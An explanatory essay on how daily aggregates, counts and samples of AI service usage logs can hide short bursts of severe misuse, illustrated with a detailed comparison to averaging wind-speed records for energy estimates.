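# Daily aggregates and raw event logs in AI monitoring: what averaging over time does to rare, severe events

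## From individual exchanges to daily figures: how AI use is recorded and summarised

Companies that offer AI models as a service monitor how people use them, partly to keep the service running and partly to catch misuse. They record this use in an event log, which has one entry for each exchange between a user and a model, or for each action when the model operates other software. Each entry contains the time, the account, the content or a reference to it, and any scores from automated checks. Most people who want to know how the service is being used see only aggregates. An aggregate is a single figure, such as a daily total, a mean or a rate, that summarises many entries. It covers a fixed period, called a bin, which is often an hour or a day.

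Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges in one day, and 40 of them are severe, such as a user seeking help with a biological weapon or working through a break-in to a hospital's network. All 40 occur within the same 20 minutes. Such exchanges are tail events, meaning that they lie at the extreme end of a distribution, here the distribution of potential harm. A daily chart of total exchanges would show 10 million with or without them. A chart of the share that were severe would show four in a million, but it would show the same figure if the 40 had come from unconnected people over the whole day. Whether someone who sees only the daily chart could tell that anything had happened depends on what the service computed before drawing it and what data it still holds when someone asks a follow-up question.

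### From log entry to deletion

The service writes an entry for each of the 40, and how much an investigator can later learn from an entry depends on what the engineers chose to record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording inputs, outputs, and the model's version and configuration, so that someone can retrace what led to an incident. Practice often falls short of this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version and prompt templates were in use, but in many current deployments they would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Some of the information was never recorded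 and can't be recovered.

A classifier, an automated model that looks for harmful content, then gives the exchange a severity score from 0 to 1 for how harmful it appears. (Some services use a few fixed levels instead, as Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts.) An exchange can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so most of its detail is lost when it is reduced to one number. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing software, or may be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The single exchange looks the same in both cases, so it gets the same score.

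If the score passes a set threshold, the service flags the exchange. With a threshold of 0.8, exchanges that score 0.81 and 0.99 get the same flag, and the difference between them is lost unless the service also stores the scores. Some flagged exchanges are harmless. A severe exchange that scores 0.79 gets no flag, which is probably the most consequential loss in the chain, because much of the later processing covers only flagged exchanges. Sidhu and colleagues describe detection in layers: fast classifiers screen exchanges as they happen, slower and more expensive ones re-examine those flagged, and offline monitors periodically search the logs for failures the real-time checks missed. Only the periodic search has much chance of finding the exchange that scored 0.79.

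After treating each exchange on its own, the service groups exchanges by account. According to Sumers and colleagues, services usually do this by turning classifier signals into a figure for each user, such as a violation rate. A rate leaves out timing, so 40 violations in 20 minutes and 40 spread over a year produce the same figure if the two users made the same number of requests. Besides how often harmful content appears, Microsoft's system scores customers on how severe it is, the trend, and signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safeguards.

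Sumers and colleagues built a summarisation system to run alongside the classifiers. A language model condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens, then condenses hundreds of those summaries, typically all from one user, into a report that cites representative exchanges. Reviewers can follow the citations back to the original text, which they cannot do with an ordinary aggregate. Human raters judged 96% of the single-exchange summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The reports on whole accounts were harder to grade, but the method caught attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which were not on its list of harms.

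A person may then look at our exchange, though often nobody does. At Microsoft, flagged material "might be sampled" for review by another AI model, and an employee steps in only in some cases, such as when the automated reviewer is not confident enough. Customers with sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review. In the system that Sumers and colleagues describe, Anthropic's reviewers start with the report on the account. If they agree that it points to a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

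Monitoring tools also count each exchange towards a total. The dashboard in Microsoft's *Risks & Safety monitoring* charts the number and rate of blocked requests over time, broken down by category and severity. A separate pane lists potentially abusive users, each with an abuse score, but only if the customer sends user identifiers with the requests. Otherwise, the customer sees only the totals. OpenAI's *Usage* describes how organisations can retrieve figures on their own traffic by the minute, hour or day, with a day as the default. These figures are counts of requests and tokens, which customers can group by user or model. They include nothing about harm, which is reasonable for a tool of that kind but means that a harmful exchange looks like any other.

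The public gets even coarser figures. Anthropic reports a single total of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. OpenAI publishes the share of ChatGPT messages from each age group as a 28-day moving average.

Even stored figures lose detail as they age. According to AWS's *GetMetricStatistics*, CloudWatch, Amazon's cloud monitoring service, keeps one-minute figures for 15 days, then merges them into five-minute figures, and after 63 days into hourly ones. A 20-minute burst that first covered about twenty points on a chart ends up in one or two. CloudWatch also needs raw data points to calculate percentiles, so a customer who sent only summary statistics cannot get percentiles later, except in trivial cases.

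Last, the service deletes the raw entry, on a schedule that depends on privacy rules and contracts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives two schedules for models that Amazon hosts. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier flagged, and for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it keeps all traffic, in both cases for up to 30 days. Under the first schedule, the abuse team has no text to review for the severe exchange that scored 0.79. After the raw entries are deleted, only the aggregates that the service has already computed remain.

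### Averaging, counting and sampling

People use "daily data" for the results of at least three different operations, and the 40 exchanges fare very differently under each.

An average is the sum of a value over every entry in the bin, divided by the number of entries. In the example, there are about 250,000 other exchanges for each severe one, so even a score of 1 hardly moves the mean, and its effect shrinks as the service gets busier.

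To produce a count, a monitoring system checks whether each entry qualifies, for instance whether its score is above a threshold, and adds up those that do. If 40 exchanges qualify, the count is 40 whether the service handles ten million exchanges or a billion. The count omits when in the day those exchanges happened and who they came from, and its accuracy depends on the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in ten thousand, a day of ten million exchanges adds about 1,000 false flags to the 40 correct ones.

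A rate is a count divided by a total, though it is easy to mistake for the count itself. It equals the mean of a column of ones and zeros, so harmless traffic dilutes it as it does any other mean. On a day of heavy traffic, the number of blocked requests can rise while the block rate falls.

Sampling keeps some entries whole and discards the rest. Each entry kept still has its text, time and account, but chance determines whether a particular tail event is among them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* draws on a 0.1% sample of users who joined between October 2025 and May 2026, which is a sensible basis for describing how habits develop. A 0.1% sample of the example day would hold 10,000 exchanges and most likely none of the 40. The unit sampled also matters, because if a single account sent all 40, a sample of accounts would contain either all of them or none.

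Real systems combine these operations, and their order can matter more than which ones are used. If a service samples first and classifies afterwards, it will usually discard the 40 before they reach a classifier. A service that classifies everything and then samples from the flagged exchanges draws from a far smaller pool, in which the 40 make up a noticeable share.

### Why organisations summarise, and what is known of their practice

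The most obvious reason to summarise AI use, despite losing information at nearly every step, is its volume. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Even the example day's much smaller total of 10 million entries would take some 3,500 people a full eight-hour shift to read, at ten seconds an entry. Machines read faster, but Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions classifiers that must process trillions of tokens without using too much computing power or penalising harmless users. Summaries can also be charted, which makes trends and outages easier to see than in a log.

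Cost and privacy both come up in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The report catalogues what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how many companies keep logs or for how long. Its quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

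Several attendees named the cost of comprehensive monitoring as a barrier, and some said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of it. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on a trade-off between privacy and granularity, and a warning that timestamps and details of activity could help a third party identify users. However, the exact time of each exchange is also the detail that would distinguish a burst of 40 exchanges in 20 minutes from 40 in a day. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs complete enough to trace an incident but also want companies to collect as little sensitive data as possible, and they acknowledge that these aims can conflict.

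Fragmented logging is one of the problems NIST identified. Large AI services run on many machines, often across several companies, and attendees reported trouble with logging in such distributed infrastructure. Drawing on the literature, Rao and colleagues add that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many interacting agents at the same instant. If the pieces of one exchange sit in different systems, someone has to join them before grouping exchanges by account. A daily total is much easier to produce, because each system can produce its own count and the counts can be added together.

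The other is the question of how often to monitor, which NIST leaves open. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wondered whether monitoring should run on a fixed schedule, in response to events, or both. For the 40 exchanges, a daily check may come up to 24 hours after the burst, while a check triggered by a cluster of flags could come during it.

Public documents give only a rough idea of what individual companies do. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found explicit monitoring of model outputs in six and vague or high-level commitments in the other five. They warn that frameworks do not reflect everything a company does internally. Their table, for example, lists no mention of user monitoring for Anthropic, although Anthropic describes elsewhere how it investigates patterns of violations by account and compares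 spikes in an account's activity with typical use. There is less evidence on how well monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry literature, found that most sources on monitoring generative AI claim use in production without evaluating it. One vendor cites more than 4,000 teams as users and another cites more than 10 billion monitored outputs, but neither figure measures how much misuse the tools miss.

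Measuring what a summary loses requires the full record, and much of the relevant information about AI services is proprietary. Wind researchers can make this comparison more easily. *Mind the (spectral) gap* (2023) summarised 10-minute records of wind speed using averages and single readings at regular intervals, then compared each version with the original. It found that averaging preserves the mean but reduces the variance.

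## How averaging changes the distribution of wind speeds

Climate researchers have a storage problem similar to that of AI companies. Their models simulate decades of weather, and keeping every step would take too much space, so they usually publish wind speeds at intervals of three hours to a month. Some of the published figures are block averages, which are the means of all the values in each interval. Others are instantaneous values, which are single readings kept at regular intervals, with those in between discarded. Wind farm planners use both kinds to estimate how much electricity a site will yield over a turbine's lifetime. In *Mind the (spectral) gap*, Nina Effenberger, Nicole Ludwig and Rachel White note that many studies do not state which kind they used, although the choice can change the estimate by up to a third.

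### What a block average keeps

On a day when the wind blows at 5 metres per second (m/s) except for a 20-minute gale at 25 m/s, the daily mean is 5.3 m/s. Wind records usually hold one value for every ten minutes, so the gale fills two of the day's 144 values, much as the 40 severe exchanges fill 20 minutes of the example day. Averaging a year of such daily means gives the same figure as averaging all the ten-minute values, because every day contributes the same number of values. But no daily mean comes near 25 m/s. Nobody could recover the gale from the daily mean alone, although a stored daily maximum would reveal it.

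Averaging also narrows the spread of the values. The usual measure of spread is the variance, σ², which is the mean squared distance from the mean. Suppose that a bin holds n values, each with variance σ², and that the correlation between two values depends only on how many steps apart they are. Call the correlation at a distance of k steps ρₖ. The variance of the sum of the n values is the total of the covariances of all pairs, including each value paired with itself. The self-pairs contribute nσ². There are n − k pairs at a distance of k steps, and each counts twice, so together they contribute 2(n − k)ρₖσ². The block average is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

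variance of the block average = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ], summing over k from 1 to n − 1

One windy ten minutes usually follows another, so the 144 values in a day are correlated. If they were independent, every ρₖ would be zero and only 1/144 of the variance, less than 1%, would remain after averaging. If the correlation is instead multiplied by 0.98 with each ten-minute step, it is still 0.89 after an hour and 0.48 after six hours. The expression in square brackets is then about 67, and 46% of the variance remains. Averaging 144 such readings therefore smooths the record only about as much as averaging two independent ones. More of the variance remains with shorter bins, 80% for six hours and 89% for three.

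How much information a daily average loses depends heavily on how long events last. A three-day storm raises three daily means and stays visible. Almost all the variation caused by a 20-minute gale falls within a single day, so averaging removes it.

Instantaneous values avoid this loss because each comes straight from the original distribution. Taking a reading every three hours keeps one in 18 of the ten-minute values and gives a one in nine chance of catching the gale. When a reading does catch it, the gale makes up one of the day's eight readings, far more than its true share. Over a year of such days, with the gale at a random time each day, the days that miss it and the days that overcount it roughly cancel, so the sample has about the right spread even though it misses the gale on eight days out of nine.

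Regular readings can also mislead if their timing matches a cycle in the wind. Daily readings at noon, for example, miss the wind at night. In *The Effect of Averaging, Sampling, and Time Series Length*, Gross, Magar and Peña (2020) found that a bias appeared as they lengthened the interval between readings. They think the wind's daily cycle is the most probable cause.

How much variance averaging removes also depends on the time scales on which the wind varies. Meteorologists show these with a power spectrum, a plot of how much of the variance comes from slow changes and how much from fast ones. In 1957 Isaac Van der Hoven found one peak for weather systems, which take hours to days to pass, and another for turbulence, which lasts seconds to minutes. Between them is a range with little variance, called the spectral gap, which he placed at roughly 17 minutes to three hours. Lengthening a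 bin from 20 minutes to two hours should therefore remove little extra variance. A daily bin is well beyond the gap and also averages out the difference between day and night.

Researchers still dispute how wide the gap is and whether it exists everywhere. Lopez-Villalobos, Rodriguez-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of wind power spectrum analysis over resource assessment*, point out that Van der Hoven combined separate records from different heights into one spectrum and took the turbulence peak from measurements during a hurricane. They recorded the wind every second for a year at La Ventosa, a very windy place in southern Mexico. They found a gap from 12 minutes to two hours, but the wind did not vary much more at the neighboring turbulent timescales than within the gap.

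### Averages and single readings at eight sites

Effenberger and colleagues used records from eight sites. Two British wind farms, a Dutch mast at sea and a mountainous site in the United States had instruments 59 to 116 metres up, about the height of a turbine's hub, and records of 1,083 to 1,687 complete days. The other four sites were German weather stations with masts only 10 metres high but 18 to 31 years of data. The researchers dropped every day with a missing reading, then produced averages and instantaneous values at intervals of three hours, six hours and a day.

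Averaging wind speeds over longer periods steadily reduced their variance, while single readings taken every three or six hours had a variance close to that of the original data. One reading a day kept far more of the variance than a daily average did, and at some sites it kept more than a six-hourly average, which uses 36 readings.

Effenberger and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the whole distribution had changed. For every wind speed, the test compares the share of values at or below that speed in the two records, and it keeps only the largest gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both records came from the same distribution. They treated p-values of 0.05 or less as evidence of a difference.

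At Penmanshiel, one of the British wind farms, the test against the ten-minute data gave a p-value of about 0.006 for both three- and six-hourly averages, and 1.40 × 10⁻⁷ for daily averages. The preprint of *Mind the (spectral) gap* omits the minus sign from the exponent, but the journal version includes it. The test found no difference for instantaneous values at three hours (p = 0.81) or six hours (p = 0.96), but it did find one for daily instantaneous values (p = 0.007).

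The other sites mostly followed the same pattern. Three-hourly averages differed detectably from the ten-minute data at seven of the eight sites, while three-hourly instantaneous values did not differ detectably at any of them. At Owez, the Dutch site, neither the three-hourly nor the six-hourly averages differed detectably. Fichtelberg in Germany, which had the lowest mean wind of the eight, was the only site where six-hourly instantaneous values did.

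I would not read much into how small the p-values are.

The p-values shrink as a record gets longer, even when the gap stays the same, which is partly why the 29-year Fichtelberg record produces values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁷. The test also assumes independent readings, but successive ten-minute wind speeds are far from independent. The changes in variance, and in the energy estimates below, are a better guide to the size of the loss.

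### Fitting a curve to averaged wind

Wind engineers often summarise a site by fitting a Weibull distribution, a family of mostly lopsided curves that matches many wind records well. The version that Effenberger and colleagues used has three parameters, a shape β, a scale λ and a location θ, which is the lowest possible speed. The density at wind speed w, for w above θ, is

f(w) = (β/λ) × ((w − θ)/λ)^(β−1) × exp[−((w − θ)/λ)^β]

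As the averaging bins grew longer, the fitted curve's scale fell, its location rose and its shape stayed about the same. Averaging narrows the distribution, and with a fixed shape the curve's width is proportional to its scale, λ, so the scale has to fall. A smaller scale alone would also lower the mean, which averaging leaves unchanged, so the location has to rise. All three parameters barely changed for instantaneous values taken every three or six hours. The pattern was the same with a generalised gamma distribution, another family of curves.

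Zhou and Esau (2024), in *The impact of time series length and temporal resolution*, found the same loss of spread, although their fitted parameters changed differently. They compared daily with hourly data over nine years at one Norwegian station, and the shape parameter rose by 48% while the scale stayed within 1%. They used the two-parameter Weibull curve, which always starts at zero, so only a change of shape can narrow it without moving its mean. The energy density they calculated from the daily data was 34% too low.

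A curve that fits the original wind speeds may also no longer fit once they are averaged. Bett, Thornton and Clark (2015), in *Using the Twentieth Century Reanalysis to assess climate variability*, drew 400,000 random wind speeds from a lopsided distribution and averaged them in groups of four. The mean stayed the same and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, halved, as the formula predicts for independent values. Both tails moved towards the middle, so the distribution looked less like a Weibull curve and more like a symmetric bell curve. When they averaged the same winds as vectors, taking direction into account, the mean speed also halved, because winds from opposite directions cancel.

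Bett and colleagues fitted Weibull curves to daily mean winds across Europe from 1871 to 2010, using a reconstruction of past weather. At most locations very few of the fits passed a statistical test, and they expect percentiles calculated from such fits to be highly inaccurate. Effenberger and colleagues judged their daily fits from plots and were more satisfied, though some fits matched less well at high wind speeds. They gave up on fitting monthly averages, which no longer resembled a Weibull curve at all.

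### Why energy estimates magnify the loss

The power in moving air rises with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed gives eight times the power. On the day with the gale, the two gale readings account for 64% of the energy in the wind. Power calculated from the daily mean of 5.3 m/s is only 43% of the true average. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, applying it to an average gives a lower result than applying it to each value and then averaging. If the curve bends downwards, the result is higher, and for a straight line the two are equal.

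Gross and colleagues worked out how large the error can become for wind power density, the average power passing through each square metre of air. If wind speeds follow a two-parameter Weibull distribution with shape β, the cube of the mean speed gives this fraction of the true figure:

Γ(1 + 1/β)³ / Γ(1 + 3/β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The scale parameter cancels out, so the fraction depends only on the shape parameter. For a shape of 2, a common value for wind, the fraction is π/6, or about 52%. A broader distribution with a shape of 1.5 gives 37%, and a narrower one with a shape of 3 gives 71%.

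These figures are for an average over the whole record. A daily average keeps some of the variance, so it should underestimate power by less. The effect is simplest to calculate for a symmetric bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where the average cubed speed is μ³ + 3μσ². If averaging keeps a fraction f of the variance, the power estimate falls to (μ² + 3fσ²)/(μ² + 3σ²) of its true value. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, as is roughly the case for wind, the fractions of variance from the earlier example give 95% of the true power density for three-hourly averages, 91% for six-hourly averages and 77% for daily averages.

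Measured losses vary around these values. Gross and colleagues used a year of ten-minute data from each of two tall masts, one in Denmark and one in Mexico. Averaging over 24 hours led to an underestimate of 10–15% at both masts. Single readings taken 24 hours apart led to errors of about the same size, but in either direction. The error was about 2.5% with readings six hours apart and below 1% with readings one or two hours apart.

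Ólafsson and Poret (2007) used averages as long as a month in *Aspects of temporal and spatial variability of winds*. On flat land, hourly observations gave about 170% of the energy calculated from the monthly mean, so the monthly mean captured about 59% of the hourly figure, not far above the 52% for a record averaged into a single number. Hourly data differed from 12-hourly data by about 10% and from three-hourly data by about 3%.

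A turbine's output stops following the cube of the wind speed at higher speeds, so Effenberger and colleagues ran their four long German wind records through the power curve of an Enercon turbine. Daily averages underestimated the electricity produced by up to 34.48%, six-hourly averages by up to 15.45% and three-hourly averages by up to 10.06%. With instantaneous values, the errors stayed below 1.57% for readings taken every six hours and below 0.29% for readings taken every three.

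The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Three-hourly averages underestimated electricity output at all four stations, so the shortfall grew over the years. Three-hourly instantaneous values slightly overestimated it at three stations and underestimated it at the fourth. The ordering was similar in one climate model's output, where six-hourly instantaneous values came closest to the three-hourly ones and daily averages were furthest away.

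The largest of these percentages probably overstate the error for a working wind farm. The four German masts measured wind at 10 metres, where it averaged between 2.6 and 7.0 m/s, but the turbine is 79 metres high and would be exposed to stronger winds. In weak wind, a turbine operates mostly on the part of its power curve that bends upwards, where averaging causes the largest errors.

### When daily averages cost little

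Several studies found much smaller losses. Veronesi and Grassi (2015), in *Comparison of hourly and daily wind speed observations*, compared five years of hourly observations from British weather stations with daily averages from the same places. The daily averages had a much smaller standard deviation because they smoothed out the extremes. Yet the error margins were low when Veronesi and Grassi estimated the electricity from a 3-megawatt turbine with its hub at 100 metres. An early report from Battelle's Pacific Northwest Laboratories, *Accuracy of wind power estimates*, puts the underestimate from longer averaging at less than 10%.

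At La Ventosa, there was no such loss over the full year. Lopez-Villalobos and colleagues calculated the output of a 2-megawatt Vestas turbine from wind speeds averaged over one minute, five minutes, ten minutes, an hour and six hours. Estimated output for the year was 0.4% higher with six-hour averages than with ten-minute ones. It was 1.4% higher in winter, when the wind was strongest, and 1.3% lower in spring.

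The turbine's power curve explains how averaging can raise an estimate of its output as well as lower it. This turbine starts generating at 3 m/s, reaches full output at 13.5 m/s and shuts down at 25 m/s to prevent damage. If the wind alternates between zero and 5 m/s, the average of 2.5 m/s implies no electricity, although the turbine generates some half the time. If it alternates between 11 and 17 m/s, the average of 14 m/s implies constant full output, although the turbine produces less than that at 11 m/s. At a site with both kinds of weather, the two errors partly cancel. The turbine at La Ventosa would produce about 49% of its maximum possible output over a year, so it would spend much of its time at or near full power.

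The turbine's power curve also limits how much a brief extreme can contribute to its output. A turbine produces no more at 20 m/s than at 13.5 m/s, and at 25 m/s it produces nothing. In a calculation of power density, however, each reading from the 25 m/s gale counts for 125 times as much as one at 5 m/s. Losing the gale to averaging therefore matters little when estimating the turbine's electricity, but it matters a great deal when estimating the energy in the wind.

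The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines and averaged over different periods. La Ventosa's result covers averages only up to six hours, so it is not evidence about daily averages. Abbes, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical study of the influence of the data sampling interval*, found hourly data accurate enough for energy estimates when compared with one-minute data, as one would expect from a spectral gap. Ólafsson and Poret found that the calculated energy hardly changed between six-day and 30-day averages. Averaging over six days already removes most of the variation that matters, so longer averages add little error. They also warn that the ratios can differ considerably where mountains create strong local winds.

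The length of the record can matter more than averaging. Gross and colleagues had 14 years of data from a third site, in western Denmark. The power density for the least representative year differed by about 33% from the figure for the full period, a larger error than daily averaging caused at either of the other two masts.

### Gusts and the far tail

The ten-minute records used in all these comparisons are themselves averages. Effenberger and colleagues consider the loss of faster variation a minor issue for energy forecasts, and the small differences at La Ventosa support this view. The loss matters more to an engineer who needs to know the strongest gust a turbine must survive. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (Sousa, 2026) examined second-by-second measurements within ten-minute windows at offshore, mountainous and urban sites. The variation was lopsided, with a longer tail of high speeds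 when the wind was weak and a longer tail of low speeds when it was strong. Assuming a bell curve around the ten-minute mean would therefore misrepresent the gusts inside the window.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is itself weak in the tails, because it uses only the largest gap between two cumulative curves, and both curves must reach 100% at the top. At Penmanshiel, the record of three-hourly instantaneous values has about 12,000 readings, compared with 219,000 in the original. For records of those sizes, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if the gap exceeds about 1.3 percentage points. If the strongest 1% of winds were all far too low in the thinned record and everything else matched perfectly, the gap could not exceed one percentage point, and the test would not detect the difference. For daily values the threshold is about 3.5 points, so even larger changes at the top could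 go undetected.

Estimating extremes also takes far more data than estimating averages. Zhou and Esau (2026), in *Determining the ideal length of wind speed series*, drew random samples of hourly readings from 16-year records at five Norwegian stations. About 460 readings were enough to estimate the mean wind speed to within 5%, and about 4,000 for power density. Estimating kurtosis, which depends heavily on the most extreme values, required the equivalent of 88.6 years of hourly data. Small samples tended to underestimate kurtosis because most contained too few of the rare extremes. With 720 readings, the typical estimate was more than 25% too low.

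Instantaneous wind speeds recorded every three hours can therefore match the distribution of the wind closely enough to estimate electricity output within 0.3% and still miss the strongest winds. They keep only one in every 18 ten-minute values, so the chance that they include the strongest one is one in 18, or less than 6%.

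## What means, counts and samples keep of an AI usage log

A summary of a usage log can leave out the worst 20 minutes, much as a summary of a wind record can leave out a gale. To show how, this section adds some numbers to the example day of 10 million exchanges, all invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Traffic arrives evenly around the clock, and a classifier gives every exchange a severity score. The ordinary exchanges have a mean score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, with most scores close to zero and a few far higher. On a normal day, 24 of them score above 0.9. On the example day, one account also sends 40 exchanges within 20 minutes, each scoring 0.95.

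### Why the mean hardly moves

Each of the 40 exchanges scores 0.93 above the average, so together they add about 37 points to a daily total of roughly 200,000. Over 10 million exchanges, this raises the mean from 0.02 to 0.0200037.

Nobody would notice the burst's effect on the daily mean, because the mean varies by more than that anyway. Even if the service and its users stay the same, people ask different things each day. The typical size of this chance variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of exchanges. Here it is 0.05/√10,000,000, or about 0.0000158, and the burst moves the mean by 0.24 standard errors. Moving the mean by three standard errors, a common alert threshold, would take about 510 such exchanges.

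Shorter bins help less than one might expect:

| Bin | Exchanges in bin | Severe exchanges | Rise in mean | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10,000,000 | 40 | 0.0000037 | 0.0000158 | 0.24 |
| Hour | 416,667 | 40 | 0.0000893 | 0.0000775 | 1.15 |
| Ten minutes | 69,444 | 20 | 0.000268 | 0.000190 | 1.41 |

Averaging over an hour instead of a day makes the burst 24 times as large a share of the bin. But an hourly mean covers fewer exchanges, so its chance variation grows by a factor of √24, or about 4.9, which cancels much of the gain. Ten-minute bins make the burst only slightly easier to detect, partly because it is then split between two of them. On an ordinary day, about 11 of the 144 ten-minute means would by chance be as high as those containing the burst.

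These standard errors are also too small for a real service, because they assume that exchanges are independent and that the mix of uses never changes. If the start of a school term moved the mean score by 1%, the effect would be more than 50 times that of the burst. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5-series models in ChatGPT. The median variation in these rates while one model was in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation.

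In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) write that people usually monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) by tracking mean scores and error rates over time. They warn that an agent with 87% mean accuracy may handle routine work well but fail unpredictably on the complex cases where mistakes do the most harm. Their experiment doesn't show how large this effect is. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, they could not tell runs with planted errors from clean ones because larger faults in the system masked the difference.

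*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if it gives a normal reading while the system is failing and no other signal raises an alarm. The blindness is "incidental" if some other measurement of the same data would have revealed the failure, and "structural" if none would. On the example day, the blindness is incidental while the log exists, because anyone with access can count the high scores. It becomes structural once the service has deleted the log and kept only the daily mean.

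### Why a count works

The daily exceedance count is the number of scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it is 24 on a normal day and 64 on the day of the burst. When rare events occur independently, the variance of their count equals its mean, so the normal count has a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9. The burst adds 40 to the count, which is more than eight standard deviations. By chance alone, a count of 64 or more would occur about once in 100 billion days.

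The burst is much easier to see in the count than in the mean because the count has less noise. The burst adds about the same amount to both totals, 37 points to the sum of scores used to calculate the mean and 40 to the count. But small variations in ten million scores make the daily sum vary by about 158 points. The threshold turns nearly all of those scores into zeros, which add no variation to the count.

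The share of exchanges that score above 0.9 is also a mean, and it shows the increase as well as the count does, rising from 2.4 to 6.4 per million. Dilution by harmless traffic is therefore not quite the problem. The dashboard only has to show enough digits, because both figures round to 0.00% at two decimal places.

At a threshold of 0.96, the 40 exchanges would add nothing to the count, and they would be much harder to see if there were a thousand false flags a day. Even a clear rise would be hard to explain without the text and the accounts, since a total of 64 could come from one determined person, 40 unrelated people, or a novelist and a batch of automated tests.

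WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for letting researchers record them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) plots its conversations per day and finds massive spikes after September 2024. The daily counts showed the spikes but could not explain them. The text of the conversations partly did, because the spikes coincided with a surge in messages built on repeated templates, which look more like the work of software than of people chatting. Removing those conversations shrank the spikes by more than half, but they were still anomalously large, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* leaves the later period out of its main analysis.

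### Why a good sample can miss the burst

A 1% random sample of the example day contains 100,000 exchanges. It estimates the mean score with a standard error of 0.00016, less than 1% of the true value, and it would describe the languages, topics and lengths of ordinary exchanges just as well. But each severe exchange has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample misses all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%.

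Even if the sample catches one of the burst's 40 events, a single high score gives an analyst little reason to suspect a burst. The sample includes exactly one of the 40 about 27% of the time and two or more only 6% of the time. On a normal day, it has a 21% chance of including at least one of the 24 ordinary high scorers.

The precision of an estimate depends on how many relevant cases the sample contains, and a larger sample helps only by containing more of them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states that, for AI failures, the number of labelled samples needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. In the example, estimating the mean score with a standard error of 1% takes 62,500 exchanges. Estimating a rate of four per million with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 severe cases, and finding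 that many would take 25 million exchanges, which is more than the whole day provides.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this limit with a far larger sample, about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a newer model write the next reply, and measured how often the replies showed misbehaviour. This worked well for common problems. Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and model release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only at rates of about 0.003% or higher, and that threshold is more than seven times the rate of severe exchanges in the example. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is a little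 under 10%.

In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues directly compared screening and sampling on real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model screened 20,000 conversations and flagged 800 for possible suicide risk or self-injury. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed the risk in 80. Ash had not offered crisis resources in three of those 80.

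Clinicians also read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations and found six with such content and no failures. When n cases contain no failures, the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 600 cases, the limit is 0.5%. That is 33 times the rate found by the full screening, which was three failures in 20,000, or 0.015%. A random sample of 600 would include at least one of those three conversations only about 9% of the time. Screening can miss cases too, and Stamatis and colleagues estimate that the true number of failures could be as high as 5.5, allowing for possible errors by the language model.

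Pooling several days gives a larger sample but loses detail about when things happened. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe this trade-off at Facebook, where reviewers could label roughly a thousand posts a day for each policy. For some policies, only one post in 10,000 to 100,000 was in violation, and on many days the labelled posts included no violations, even though Facebook chose carefully which posts to label. Facebook therefore reported an upper limit on the violation rate. Combining more days made the estimate steadier but smoothed out the sharp rises that the company wanted to catch. Its experts considered 30 days the longest period that would still leave major changes noticeable.

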